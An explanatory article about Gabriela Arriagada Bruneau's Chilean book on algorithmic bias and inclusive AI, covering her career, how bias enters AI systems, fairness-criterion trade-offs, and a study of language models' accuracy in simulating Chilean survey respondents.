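# Gabriela Arriagada Bruneau's Los sesgos del algoritmo: a Chilean book on algorithmic bias and inclusive AI

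## The book, its author and its reception in Chile

*Los sesgos del algoritmo: La importancia de diseñar una inteligencia artificial ética e inclusiva* is a book for general readers by the Chilean philosopher Gabriela Arriagada Bruneau. The title translates as "The Biases of the Algorithm: The Importance of Designing an Ethical and Inclusive Artificial Intelligence". The Chilean publisher La Pollera published the book in 2024. It is about how AI systems come to treat some groups of people worse than others, and what their designers could do differently.

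Arriagada Bruneau teaches at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (UC), in Santiago. Her staff profile at the university's Institute of Applied Ethics, *Gabriela Arriagada-Bruneau*, presents the book as scientific outreach, the work she does for the public alongside her research. She has published her research on bias in journal articles, chiefly a 2025 paper in *Science and Engineering Ethics* on the Bias Network Approach, a method that helps AI developers identify the biases in a project and relate them to one another.

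The book had another title until shortly before publication. Arriagada Bruneau's March 2024 CV lists it as *Más allá del sesgo de los algoritmos* ("Beyond the Bias of Algorithms"), with the same subtitle and publisher, and plans publication for the first half of 2024. By June a radio station was introducing her as the writer of *Los sesgos del algoritmo*, and her August 2024 CV also uses that title. The title of her doctoral thesis changed too, from "Beyond bias" in the March CV to "The Bias Network Approach" in the August one. Neither CV gives a reason for either change.

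### Algorithms, models and bias

*Ética y transparencia para la detección de sesgos algorítmicos de género* (Benítez Eyzaguirre, 2019) defines an algorithm, roughly, as a procedure for solving a problem through a fixed number of well-defined instructions. Recipes and long division are examples. In traditional software, programmers write the instructions for a decision themselves. For instance, a bank automating small loans can have a programmer set the income below which the program must refuse an application. Anyone who can read the code can find that rule and dispute it.

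In most current AI systems, programmers write an algorithm that learns the decision rule from examples, called training data, rather than writing the rule themselves. In supervised learning, one of the most common versions, each example has a label, which is the answer the system should learn to reproduce. *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos algorítmicos*, an article from the magazine *Nueva Sociedad*, explains this with pictures of cats and dogs. Someone collects the pictures and labels each one correctly. The algorithm searches the pictures for patterns that separate the two categories and adjusts its settings until its answers mostly match the labels. The result is the model, which can then classify an unlabeled picture as "cat" or "dog".

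Nobody gives the model a definition of a dog. If nearly all the dogs in its training data stand on grass and nearly all the cats lie on sofas, it may learn to identify dogs by the grass. It will then do well on that data and badly on a dog indoors. This kind of error matters far more when a model assesses job applicants than when it classifies pets.

Inria Chile (2026), the Chilean centre of the French research institute for digital science, gives the example of a recruitment model that learns from the CVs of white men who all went to the same school. Such a model may favour that profile when it scores new applicants. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has 1,000 old applications on file, each labelled "hired" or "not hired". Graduates of one expensive school sent 200 of them, and the company hired 60 of those graduates (30%). It hired 40 of the other 800 applicants (5%).

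A model that has to reproduce those labels will give the name of the school a lot of weight, because "hired" is six times as common among its graduates. It will then rank next year's graduates of that school higher, including the mediocre ones. The model can't distinguish whether the company hired the earlier graduates because they were better at the work or because the manager had gone to the same school, since the labels are the same in both cases.

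If the second history is the true one, this is algorithmic bias, a systematic tendency of a computer system to produce worse or unfair results for some people. A model that makes random mistakes on everyone alike is a bad model, but it isn't biased in this sense. An illustrated introduction in Spanish from Data Responsibly calls an AI system biased when using it can lead to unjust discrimination against some people or groups in favour of others. By that definition, the same model might be harmless in one office and biased in another.

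Both sources attribute bias to more than the training data. Inria Chile also mentions the code, the criteria developers use in training and the technique they choose, and Data Responsibly mentions the objectives people set for the system. Arriagada Bruneau takes a similarly broad approach, which she calls sociotechnical, meaning that an AI system is the software together with the people, institutions and purposes around it.

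### From moral philosophy to data

Arriagada Bruneau came to algorithmic bias from ethics. She took her first degree at UC between 2012 and 2014, with a thesis criticising the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's concept of a person. She then took a master's at Edinburgh, where she wrote about whether people alive today have moral obligations to future people. In December 2018 she began a doctorate at the University of Leeds on a scholarship from the Chilean state.

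At Leeds, Arriagada Bruneau's work turned towards data. Her CV of March 2026 lists some of her technical training, including a 2019 summer school on causal inference (working out cause and effect from non-experimental data) and a 2021 Python course. She also taught ethics seminars to students of mechanical engineering, computing and business. She spoke about bias as early as April 2020, four years before the book, in a seminar titled "How should we understand Bias and Fairness in Data Science?" at a Leeds centre that trains doctoral students in AI for medicine. Her doctorate ended in January 2025, after the book came out.

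She is now an assistant professor of AI and data ethics at UC, with a joint post in the Institute of Applied Ethics and the Institute of Mathematical and Computational Engineering. The joint post is a little unusual for a philosopher, and it means many of her students are future technicians. Since March 2023 she has taught a course on ethics for data science and statistics, which covers topics such as privacy, transparency and bias through readings, laboratory sessions and practical projects.

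She also works at the Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (CENIA), Chile's national AI research centre, which she joined as a young researcher in December 2022. Her projects there have included mapping biases and finding ways to assess the social impact of AI systems. She leads the ethics group of Latam-GPT, a CENIA project that the Institute of Applied Ethics describes as the first language model created from and for Latin America.

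Some of this work reached policymakers before the book was published. Between September and November 2023, Arriagada Bruneau took part in expert meetings that a Chilean Senate commission held to prepare a framework law on AI. Her group dealt with trends, future scenarios and ethics. She also co-wrote a comparative study on how to detect and avoid harmful biases in AI for the intergovernmental forum Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC).

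She had tried to reach a wider audience before the book. Since May 2020 she has worked on FICICO, a podcast in which Spanish-speaking researchers in the philosophy of science and technology present their work in their own language. In June 2022 the business newspaper *Diario Financiero* ran her column "Algoritmos éticos, ilusión más que solución" ("Ethical algorithms, more illusion than solution"). Its title suggests some impatience with the idea that ethics can be programmed in.

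Two more books followed in 2025: *La violencia discursiva de los datos*, on disability, AI and ethics, and an English-language textbook, *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence and Information Technologies*, by Arriagada-Bruneau, López and Mendoza (2025). The 226-page textbook is mainly for advanced undergraduates, graduate students and people who work with information systems. In CENIA's launch announcement for the textbook, Arriagada Bruneau said it was important for Latin American authors and points of view to be present in these discussions. *Los sesgos del algoritmo*, which a Chilean philosopher wrote in Spanish for a Chilean publisher, fits that description at least as well as the textbook does.

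### Interviews, panels and an award

Press attention came quickly, and Radio Futuro interviewed Arriagada Bruneau in June 2024 for its programme *Palabra que es noticia*. In its headline, preserved in the link in her August 2024 CV, the station gave her view that the political and economic interests of big companies are dominating the development of AI. This claim about power goes well beyond unbalanced training data, since a company could correct every label in its files and still decide what the system is for.

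The magazine *Negocio y Construcción* also ran a piece with Arriagada Bruneau in June, on AI and its social impact. Her institute reposted it under a headline to the effect that technologies are not neutral, since they are tools people use in society and human interests and values shape their effects. Radio Cooperativa's science section asked whether AI is an ethical technology. CNN Chile interviewed her about the book in its *Entrevistas CNN* slot, and its programme *Futuro 360* had her on to explain why "dissident science" matters. Radio Pauta's programme *El bien común* interviewed her under the title "Cómo combatir los sesgos de la Inteligencia Artificial" ("How to combat the biases of artificial intelligence").

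The book probably wasn't the only reason for this media attention. *Futuro 360* had already featured her three times in 2023, on AI and feminism in March, on the first Chilean cyborg in June and on an OpenAI project in November. Radio Pauta had interviewed her in March 2024, when the book still had its old title. Producers already knew her as someone who could talk about the ethics of AI, and the new book gave them a reason to invite her.

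Technical schools were interested too. In July 2024, the informatics engineering department of the University of Santiago (USACH) and the Faculty of Engineering held a panel called "Ética e Inteligencia Artificial: los sesgos del algoritmo". In its headline about the event, the department stressed the importance of developing technology ethically. In August, the school of informatics at Duoc UC, a vocational institute, invited Arriagada to a discussion of ethics and bias in AI, where her contribution again had the book's title. These panels brought the book's theme to students who will go on to build software and make design decisions.

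In September she presented the book at the summit of Fundación País Digital, a foundation that promotes digital technology in Chile. The same month she spoke on a panel about accessible, fair and transparent AI at a hackathon, a short programming competition. Her 2026 CV lists the hackathon under the names of OpenAI, the Chilean investment firm Fintual and the science ministry, among others.

The reception just described consists of interviews, panels and presentations, and Arriagada Bruneau took part in all of them. These appearances were publicity, in which she explained her argument to people who mostly had not read the book yet. They are good evidence that broadcasters and engineering schools found the topic timely, but they do not assess the book critically. None of these items is an independent review, in which a reader with no stake in the book checks its examples and says where the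 reasoning fails. Her CV lists no such reviews, but authors rarely list other people's reviews, so this is little evidence of whether any exist. The researcher portal of ANID, Chile's national research agency, includes *Los sesgos del algoritmo* among her publications, which only confirms that the book exists.

In 2024 the newspaper *El Mercurio* and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez gave Arriagada Bruneau their young leaders award, which goes to a hundred people. It is her one formal honour from this period. According to her 2026 CV, the award recognised her work on inclusive AI and her efforts to spread AI ethics in the region. That description does not mention the book, but a popular book published that year presumably counts towards those efforts, along with her talks, podcast and teaching.

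Two years later she was still speaking regularly in public on the subject. On 27 June 2026 the state broadcaster, Televisión Nacional de Chile (TVN), released the second episode of its podcast *TVN Exponencial*, in which Carolina Urrejola interviews her. TVN (2026) introduces the episode by asking who controls the decisions of the machines that people use every day. The listed topics include the need for a sociotechnical view of AI development, the rise of "tecno-oligarquías" (techno-oligarchies) and the balances that society needs as AI grows. The concern about concentrated power is similar to the one in Radio Futuro's 2024 headline. The project's home page, TVN's *Exponencial* (2026), names her own research centre, CENIA, as editorial partner, so she was not entirely an outsider.

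## How bias enters an AI system

Arriagada Bruneau argued in the press in 2024 that technologies are not neutral, a claim that is part of her sociotechnical view of AI. The book's subtitle similarly presents an ethical and inclusive AI as something people have to design.

Arriagada Bruneau sets out her argument step by step in her academic work, which has more room for it than interviews do. Most of the argument is in her doctoral thesis, dated February 2024, a few months before the book appeared.

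### Why she thinks technology isn't neutral

In *The Bias Network Approach*, Arriagada Bruneau (2024) criticises technocentrism, the habit of answering social and ethical problems with more technology. In her description, technocentrists may well accept that human prejudice gets into AI systems, but she objects to their treating it as a kind of contamination that better techniques will eventually remove. Judging by its title, her 2022 column on ethical algorithms makes a similar criticism.

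Part of her case concerns two meanings of "bias". In statistics, a biased sample is one that doesn't match the population, while in law or psychology, bias usually means prejudice against somebody. The thesis cites a 2019 report by Jess Whittlestone and colleagues for the point that a dataset can be statistically unbiased and still carry social prejudice. In *Sesgos fantásticos*, Barriere, a computer scientist at the University of Chile, gives a simple example. Data showing that most chief executives are men is accurate, but being a man isn't what makes someone good at the job. A model that learns from this data may still treat being a man as a qualification.

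She also argues that putting a number on something doesn't make it neutral. In her 2023 talk *Desafíos éticos actuales a la luz de la revolución sociotecnológica del GPT3*, she showed code that ChatGPT had written in December 2022 for Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, to identify a good scientist. The code relied on stereotypes about race and sex. When she ran her own test in May 2023, the stereotypes were gone, and a good scientist was now someone with a name, a field and at least ten publications. This is clearly better, but the threshold of ten is also a choice, and it counts against people who are young or who took years off to look after children.

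Data Responsibly traces the broad idea to a 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, which distinguished bias that exists in society before the system is built, bias from its technical design, and bias that emerges once people use it.

### Seven points where people decide

In *A Bias Network Approach (BNA) to Encourage Ethical Reflection Among AI Developers*, Arriagada-Bruneau, López and Davidoff (2025) drew on 26 publications to lay out the usual stages of an AI project and the biases that researchers associate with each. They also interviewed three developers of a Chilean project whose model picks out diseases, medications and other details from the text of referrals on the public hospitals' waiting list. The interviews covered decisions the team had already made and showed where bias could have entered. Hospitals weren't using the model yet, and the study didn't measure any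 effect on patients.

A project starts when someone chooses a problem. The waiting list was an obvious candidate, since in 2017 more than 1.5 million people were on it and the average wait was over 400 days. By extracting diseases from referrals, the model could help the health ministry see which conditions have the longest queues. But patients who were never referred are missing from this data, so a ministry that planned only from these counts would leave them out. Who takes part at this stage matters, because people tend to notice the problems they know. Arriagada-Bruneau (2025) makes a similar complaint about ethical frameworks for AI in *Descolonizar la Ética de Inteligencia Artificial para Políticas Públicas Inclusivas*. She says they mostly reflect the interests and narratives of the Global North.

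Next, the developers need data. The waiting-list team requested records from 29 health services under Chile's transparency law, and 23 agreed. Some centres kept manual databases, and the quality varied widely. One developer pointed out that richer municipalities have better data management systems, so a patient's chance of appearing properly in the dataset may depend on where they live.

The team then kept only diagnoses of more than 100 characters, which left 107,235 of nearly 995,000 distinct ones. Dental entries tend to be shorter, so this rule probably excluded many of them. But the team had a dentist available to work on the data, and it ended up annotating 2,067 dental referrals and 2,933 medical ones. Dental cases made up 41% of this set but only 12% of the original data. One developer said the team hadn't made "any conscious decisions about it".

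Labels come from people too. In the waiting-list project, annotators marked which words named a disease or a body part, which is fairly uncontroversial. Other labels depend on who assigns them. Barriere cites research in which annotators from different backgrounds disagreed about what counts as hate speech. If the annotators all come from one group, the model learns that group's standard and applies it to everyone else's posts.

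Developers also have to choose a goal for the model. The waiting-list team aimed for a high F1 score, which combines the share of marked items that are correct with the share of items that should be marked that the model finds. Its model scored 80.27 out of 100, better than the baseline. A single score like this can rise more from improvement on common cases than on rare ones, so a small group may gain little when it rises. One developer blamed the team's engineering background for its focus on F1, and admitted never having asked, "How is that 'best metric' going to help?" Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues call this professional bias and think the research literature neglects it.

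At the testing stage, someone decides whom to test the model on and whether to report results by group. A model can do well on a benchmark from one country and badly in another country. El Mostrador's *Sesgos en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports on a study that compared how AI models performed in Chile and the United States and found notable differences in how they represented women, older people, religious people and people with less education.

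Using a system brings new decisions, including how much weight staff should give its answers. In her 2023 talk, Arriagada Bruneau warned of automation bias, where people accept an automated recommendation despite evidence that it's wrong. The harm is worse when nobody can appeal. In *¿Cómo navegar el camino hacia la ética en IA?*, López Moncada, Davidoff and Arriagada Bruneau note that the risks of AI often appear only after the research project ends, and that people may have no way to ask for a correction. The waiting-list developers said they had a blind spot about who in the ministry would use their model, and hadn't considered a channel for reporting errors.

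Finally, a system may learn from results it helped to produce. If a model wrongly clears a sick patient and the hospital orders no further tests, the patient will still be recorded as healthy when the next version of the model is trained on that file. Social networks have a milder version of this problem. Abeliuk's *Sesgos algorítmicos en las redes sociales* describes how recommendation systems can reinforce users' existing biases.

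Describing bias stage by stage makes it look more orderly than it is. In the waiting-list project, record-keeping habits in clinics affected which referrals the team kept, and therefore what the model learned. Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues criticise what they call the isolationist approach, which assigns each bias to one stage and gives it a separate remedy. A bias that developers treat at one stage can come back later, and the number of separate biases can overwhelm a small team. Reuters Institute's *It's a feature, not a bug* describes a workshop whose organisers presented 33 biases. Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues propose the Bias Network Approach in response.

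### An invented diagnostic model

In an invented example that doesn't come from the book, a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 800 men and 200 women. The model misdiagnoses 5% of the men and 20% of the women, or 40 people in each group. The hospital can truthfully report 92% accuracy, since the model made 80 errors in 1,000 patients, but a woman is four times as likely as a man to get a wrong answer. If the test had included equal numbers of men and women, the same model would have scored 87.5%.

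Reporting the results by sex would reveal this gap but not a problem with the labels, because an "error" here means that the model's answer differs from the patient's record, which may itself be wrong.

Suppose past doctors missed the disease in 30 of every 100 sick women and recorded those 30 as healthy. A model that reproduces the records perfectly will miss the same 30 and still score perfectly when tested against those records. Adding records from more women at the same hospitals doesn't help. With 10,000 sick women in the data, the model misses 3,000. The Alan Turing Institute uses the term "diagnostic decision bias" for medical datasets that carry clinicians' implicit biases in this way.

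This example assumes that the model copies the doctors perfectly, which may not happen. If the doctors had missed 30 women at random, a model might learn the right pattern from the other 70 and do better than the doctors. The danger is greatest when the missed women have something in common, such as less typical symptoms, because the model can then learn that these symptoms mean a woman is healthy.

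### What technical remedies can fix

An engineer could reply that both problems are technical faults that can be fixed. Barriere describes several remedies, one of which is to weight each training example by the inverse of its group's share of the data. If women made up 20% of the training data, each woman would get a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and each man a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. During training, a mistake about a woman would then weigh four times as much as one about a man, and the two groups would count equally overall.

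Developers can also repeat examples from the smaller group or create altered copies, such as a sentence about Jane the engineer to match one about John. A more elaborate method, adversarial training, uses a second model trained to predict a job applicant's sex from the first model's internal representation of the CV. The training penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct, which pushes it to rely on other information.

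Methods like these could work well for the gap between 5% and 20%. If the model does badly on women because it has seen few of them, rebalancing addresses the cause. Weighting adds no new information about women, though, so collecting more records is usually better where possible. Arriagada Bruneau doesn't dismiss this work, and the textbook she wrote with colleagues covers debiasing strategies and ways to evaluate them. The 2025 paper on the waiting list makes the narrower criticism that most of these techniques act on a single step and don't account for what happens later.

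In her thesis, Arriagada Bruneau adds a practical difficulty raised by the AI researcher Sara Hooker. To rebalance data, developers need to know in advance which characteristic is behind the problem. They also need complete labels for it and for every proxy, meaning any other variable from which a model could infer it. A hospital may record sex reliably, but few image or video collections have labels for everything that might matter. Arriagada Bruneau also cites a warning that debiasing can hide useful evidence. For example, a company can learn that it has a pay gap from a model that reproduces it.

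None of these methods alone would find the 30 missed women, because they all start from the existing labels. Better labels would help, and the hospital could get them by following its patients for several years or retesting some of them with a more reliable method. This is also technical work, so the engineer's objection still has some force. But somebody first has to suspect the old diagnoses, and somebody has to pay for checking them, and a perfect test score gives them no reason to start. The sociotechnical argument seems strongest here. The remedies Inria Chile proposed in 2026 fit that argument, since they combine more diverse data and bias audits with the involvement of experts in ethics and social science from the design stage.

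### When two fairness criteria conflict

Even with accurate labels, developers have to decide what equal treatment means. A fairness criterion turns that decision into a measurable rule. One criterion requires equal error rates, so that the model misses the same share of ill people in each group and wrongly flags the same share of healthy people. Another requires a positive result to be equally reliable in each group. These criteria can conflict when an illness is more common in one group.

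Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen 100 men, 50 of whom are ill, and 100 women, 20 of whom are ill. The model flags 80% of the ill people and 20% of the healthy people in both groups. The hospital could instead set a stricter threshold for women, so that the model flags them only when the signs are stronger.

| | Men | Women, same error rates | Women, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 50 | 20 | 20 |
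| Ill people the model flags | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| Healthy people the model flags | 10 | 16 | 3 |
| Share of ill people it misses | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% | 80% |

When the model's error rates are the same for both sexes, 80% of flagged men are ill, but only 50% of flagged women are. A stricter threshold for women makes a flag equally reliable for both, but the model then misses ill women twice as often as ill men.

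A better model would reduce the conflict but usually wouldn't remove it. If *p* is the share of a group that is ill, *r* the share of ill people the model flags and *f* the share of healthy people it flags, then the share of its flags that are correct is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *r* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, this share must differ too, unless the model never flags a healthy person or never flags an ill one.

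The hospital can't choose between the criteria by arithmetic alone. If a flag leads to a cheap blood test, extra false alarms may be acceptable in order to find more ill women, but if it leads to risky surgery, the stricter threshold looks better. The choice is an ethical one because it depends on how bad each mistake is and who is harmed by it. Courts face a similar choice with tools that predict reoffending, such as COMPAS in the United States. According to López Moncada and colleagues, COMPAS's false-positive rate was notably higher for Black people than for white people.

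Barriere, who is mostly concerned with technical methods, agrees that no universally accepted standard of fairness exists. Arriagada Bruneau goes further in her thesis, arguing that removing bias is not enough to make a system fair, because fairness also involves equity, justice and inclusion. The waiting-list developers had not reached the stage of choosing between criteria. One of them said the team hadn't thought about fairness beyond performance metrics and accuracy adjustments.

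## Who is harmed by biased systems

A hospital that compares its error rates for men and women has already decided that sex is the difference worth checking. It could also group the same patients by age, schooling or disability, and might find a gap that the first comparison did not show.

Judging by headlines and event titles, the publicity for *Los sesgos del algoritmo* focused mostly on whether technology is neutral and who controls it, rather than on particular cases of harm. Arriagada Bruneau's other work gives a clearer idea of which groups she has in mind. She has written or spoken about women, Latin Americans, people with disabilities, and neurodivergent people, whose minds work differently from what society treats as typical (autistic people, for example).

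### Women

The best-known evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph of their face. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii made the programs. Existing collections of test photos showed mostly light-skinned people, so the researchers made their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

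All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The companies' training data wasn't public, so the test couldn't establish the cause, but a likely one is a shortage of dark-skinned women in the photographs used for training and testing. The publicity for Arriagada Bruneau's book doesn't make clear whether she uses this study, although few introductions to algorithmic bias leave it out.

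Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018, after the companies had released new versions. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Megvii's from 34.5% to 4.1% and IBM's from 34.7% to 17%. Companies could evidently fix much of the problem within months once someone published their error rates. Amazon's program, which wasn't in the first test, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group.

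Besides guessing sex, face software can judge whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that do this. False matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A false match can lead police to the wrong person.

A program that misreads women's faces is failing at its task, but other machines may harm women even when they work as their designers intended. *Gender in the Machine*, a chapter by Arriagada Bruneau and Larrondo Pinochet for a 2025 handbook on gender and digital media, examines gender dynamics in sex robots, chatbots and AI assistants.

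Designers give these products a gender through a name, a voice, a body or a way of replying, and better training data wouldn't change that choice. A 2019 UNESCO report, *I'd Blush If I Could*, took its title from a reply that Apple's assistant Siri used to give to a sexual insult. UNESCO argued that obedient assistants with female voices reinforce the idea that women should serve others and put up with abuse. If so, these products also harm women who never use them. That harm is harder to measure than an error rate because it depends on what users come to expect of women elsewhere.

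### People with disabilities and neurodivergent people

Arriagada Bruneau's 2025 book on disability is titled *La violencia discursiva de los datos* ("The Discursive Violence of Data"). Discursive violence generally means harm people do by how they describe and classify others. Applied to data, the term suggests that a database can harm disabled people even if everyone who filled it in meant well.

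A hypothetical welfare office might record disability only as a diagnosis and a percentage of lost capacity. A model trained on these records can't take into account what someone can do with the right support, because the form had no question about it. The harm starts with the categories on the form, before anyone trains a model.

In May 2025 Arriagada Bruneau gave a lecture, "Superando los sesgos de lo 'invisible': IA, ética y discapacidad" ("Overcoming the biases of the 'invisible': AI, ethics and disability"). It was one of three keynotes at an online conference with more than forty speakers, according to the proceedings, *Horizontes éticos en la era algorítmica* (Ullauri-Betancourt, 2025). In August she spoke about "making the invisible visible".

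Many disabilities are invisible to other people. Disabled people are also often invisible in datasets, which leave them out or don't identify them, and this makes bias hard to detect. Few company files record autism, for example, and autistic applicants often have good reasons not to mention it. If a company asked everyone, it would create a sensitive list that somebody could use to discriminate.

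Even complete records might not be enough. "Disability" includes blindness, deafness, intellectual disability and many other conditions, so a single error rate for all disabled people can hide a complete failure for some of them. The failure may also have little to do with missing data. Suppose a hiring program gives points for eye contact in recorded interviews. An autistic applicant who looks away loses points for something that probably doesn't matter to the job. Adding autistic people to the training data won't help much if the designers keep awarding those points.

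Arriagada Bruneau treats neurodivergent people as more than potential victims. Her CV lists a 2023 talk on how AI could support "neurodivergent futures" and two 2024 talks on ethical and inclusive AI "from and for" neurodivergence. In June 2025 she spoke about "epistemically just" environments, meaning settings where people count as credible sources of knowledge, including about their own lives. Since July 2025 she has led a project on the autonomy and dignity of people with mental or cognitive disabilities.

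Alvarez Lozano and Vicente Munarriz, in *Discriminación en los sistemas de IA*, likewise call for the affected groups to participate actively. They take an intersectional approach, which looks at how disability combines with other disadvantages, such as those linked to gender. Most of this is conceptual argument. It gives good reasons to expect harm, but it doesn't measure how often a given system fails disabled people, or by how much.

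### People in Latin America

In her work on Latin America, Arriagada Bruneau criticizes ethical frameworks from the Global North and also studies a much older kind of classification. She and the historian José Ragas are using data science to study how biometric categories developed in notices about runaways published in Lima between 1841 and 1912.

Some of the most detailed numbers for present-day Chile come from *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro, 2025). El Mostrador and other outlets covered the study in July 2026. Mardones (2026), in *Sesgo en la IA*, called it recent, but the preprint had appeared in January 2025. Two of the three authors work at CENIA, Arriagada Bruneau's research centre.

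Some researchers and companies now use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model by age, sex, schooling, politics and similar details, and ask how that person would answer. Abeliuk and colleagues compared the answers this method produces with those of real people. They used a Chilean survey that the Centro de Estudios Públicos (CEP), a think tank, ran in late 2022, and the 2020 American National Election Studies. They cut the American data from over 8,000 responses to 660 to make the two datasets comparable.

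In both countries, the models had to predict people's presidential vote and their opinion on abortion. For Chile, they also had to predict people's vote in the 2022 plebiscite on a new constitution. The main measure was accuracy, the share of people whose answer the model got right.

| Model | Presidential vote, US | Presidential vote, Chile | Abortion, US | Abortion, Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
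| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 64% | 56% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 62% | 61% | 52% |
| Llama-13b | 88% | 69% | 61% | 52% |
| Mistral | 84% | 54% | 59% | 45% |

The difference in the table probably isn't just because Chilean voters are harder to predict. To check this, the researchers trained a conventional statistical model, a random forest, on the survey answers and tested it on the same people. It got 92% of the American presidential votes right and 90% of the Chilean ones. The check is less convincing for abortion, where the forest scored 70% in the United States and 97% in Chile. Because the forest was tested on its own training data, it could also have scored well by memorising the answers.

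Abeliuk and colleagues attribute the gap to training data centred on the United States, an explanation that El Mostrador's *Estudio revela que la inteligencia artificial presenta sesgos al representar a mujeres* (2026) repeats. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't inspect the training data. Politics seems to explain a lot of the gap. When they removed ideology, party and political interest from the descriptions, Llama-13b's accuracy on the presidential vote fell to 61% in the United States and 54% in Chile. The model may have learned more about American parties, or party may be a weaker predictor of how Chileans vote, since party loyalty in Chile has declined.

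To compare groups within Chile, the researchers focused on Llama-13b, the best performer overall. These are its average accuracies across the three Chilean questions.

| Group in Chile | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 74% | 64% |
| Adults | 67% | 62% |
| Senior adults | 60% | 51% |
| High education | 75% | 65% |
| Low education | 62% | 58% |

The model was less accurate for women than for men in every group compared, by between 4 and 10 percentage points. It was 13 or 14 points less accurate for older people than for young adults. The accuracy gap between people with high and low education was 13 points for men and 7 for women.

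These groups overlap, since older Chileans tend to have less schooling, so the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Their coefficients imply that the odds of a correct prediction were 21% lower for women than for men, 32% lower for senior than for young adults, 21% lower for religious than for non-religious people and 40% lower for people with low education than for those with high education. For example, if the model had a 65% chance of being right about a highly educated person, it would have about a 53% chance with an otherwise similar person of low education.

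In a second regression, which allowed the effect of sex to depend on religion, non-religious women did no worse than non-religious men. The disadvantage was concentrated among religious women, whose odds of a correct prediction were about a third lower than those of religious men. The result supports the intersectional approach, since an audit that looked at sex and religion separately would have missed this pattern.

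Political identity mattered more than any of these characteristics. The odds of a correct prediction were about three times as high for people on the left or right as for people with no political identity.

In the United States, the researchers found no significant gap by sex, age, education or religion. The estimated effect of religion was the same size as in Chile, however, so the American sample may have been too small to confirm it. Mardones reports that race was one of the main dividing lines there, but the regression only weakly supports this. Race had no significant effect on its own, and the extra disadvantage for non-white women did not reach the usual threshold for significance.

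Any harm from these models depends on how people use their predictions. They were often better at matching the overall distribution of answers than at predicting individuals, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. For older Chileans, the predicted distribution got closer to the real one as individual accuracy fell. These errors may therefore matter little to someone who only wants a national total. But Naim Bro, a co-author, told Mardones that organisations increasingly use AI to replace or supplement surveys, and warned that they could make decisions on biased evidence. A ministry that asked simulated pensioners about a health reform could misjudge which pensioners support it and why.

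The researchers also tried training Llama-13b further on Chilean survey answers as a remedy. Its accuracy on the presidential vote rose from 69% to 71% but fell by two points on each of the other questions.

### Old examples and newer models

The examples of face programs from 2018 are largely out of date, at least for the companies that fixed their programs. Arriagada Bruneau's 2023 test of ChatGPT also showed progress.

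The same objection applies to the Chilean study, because all four of its models are several generations old. The study does include a small test of whether newer models do better. GPT-3.5 and its successor, GPT-4, were both 23 points less accurate on the Chilean presidential vote than on the American one, but on abortion the gap shrank from 13 points to 9. Such progress is uneven, so these results don't establish how large the gaps are in today's models, or whether they remain.

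More recent reports suggest that some stereotypes persist. El Mostrador's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos* (2026) describes research that found gender differences in the CVs AI writes, the scores it assigns and the salaries it recommends. Qué!'s *Detectan sexismo en ChatGPT con consejos laborales y salariales distintos* (2026) covers a report by the charity Plan International that found ChatGPT's advice on jobs and pay varied with the user's gender. A woman who asks for less money on a chatbot's advice may never learn that it would have advised a man differently.

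Age bias also seems to have persisted. In *La Inteligencia Artificial es incluso más edadista que machista*, Vozmediano Villanova (2026) reports on several studies in which chatbots repeated prejudices about older people and portrayed them as dependent or in need of help.

The evidence on simulated surveys is mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on European data in which telling the model each respondent's country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03, or practically nothing, to 0.52. A better prompt can help a great deal, though 0.52 is still far from a close match. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated answers came close to survey averages but got the relationship between personal characteristics and opinions wrong, sometimes reversing it. A newer model could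 therefore score better overall without representing older women any better.

Much of this testing happens outside Latin America. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) acknowledges that its data come predominantly from North America and Europe, and the parliamentary portraits in *Gender Shades* included nobody from Latin America. But *Emulating Public Opinion* (2025) studies Chile and recommends checking accuracy for subgroups as well as overall, and *Modelos de linguagem e viés político* (Freitas, Borges and Borges, 2026) asks whether language models reflect public opinion in Brazil.

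Abeliuk and colleagues checked whether their model was less accurate for Indigenous Chileans and found no significant difference. Their biggest omission seems to be disability. They had no variable for it, so their results can't show how well the models represent the disabled people Arriagada Bruneau wrote about in 2025.

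## What she asks of designers, universities and lawmakers

A model can learn about disabled people only if someone decides to ask about disability. Most of Arriagada Bruneau's recommendations concern who makes such decisions and what those people should know.

In later papers, she credits the book with two pieces of advice. One, in her 2025 article on decolonising AI ethics, is that designers should bring the richness of people's lives into their data analysis and their understanding of what they want to model. Each person, she writes, has a "submundo", a small world of their own, which can show up in training data and which AI systems then affect.

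Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss appointments. Its records show that one patient missed three, but not that the only bus reaches the clinic at noon. A designer who knew about the bus might build a tool that offers the patient afternoon appointments rather than one that gives the patient's slot to someone else.

Her other advice is to look beyond technical bias. Arriagada Bruneau and Arias (2024) cite the book in *¿Cómo integrar la ética aplicada a la inteligencia artificial en el currículo?* when they ask students to identify social and cognitive biases too. The cognitive biases include the students' own professional biases, so designers have to consider themselves a possible source of bias.

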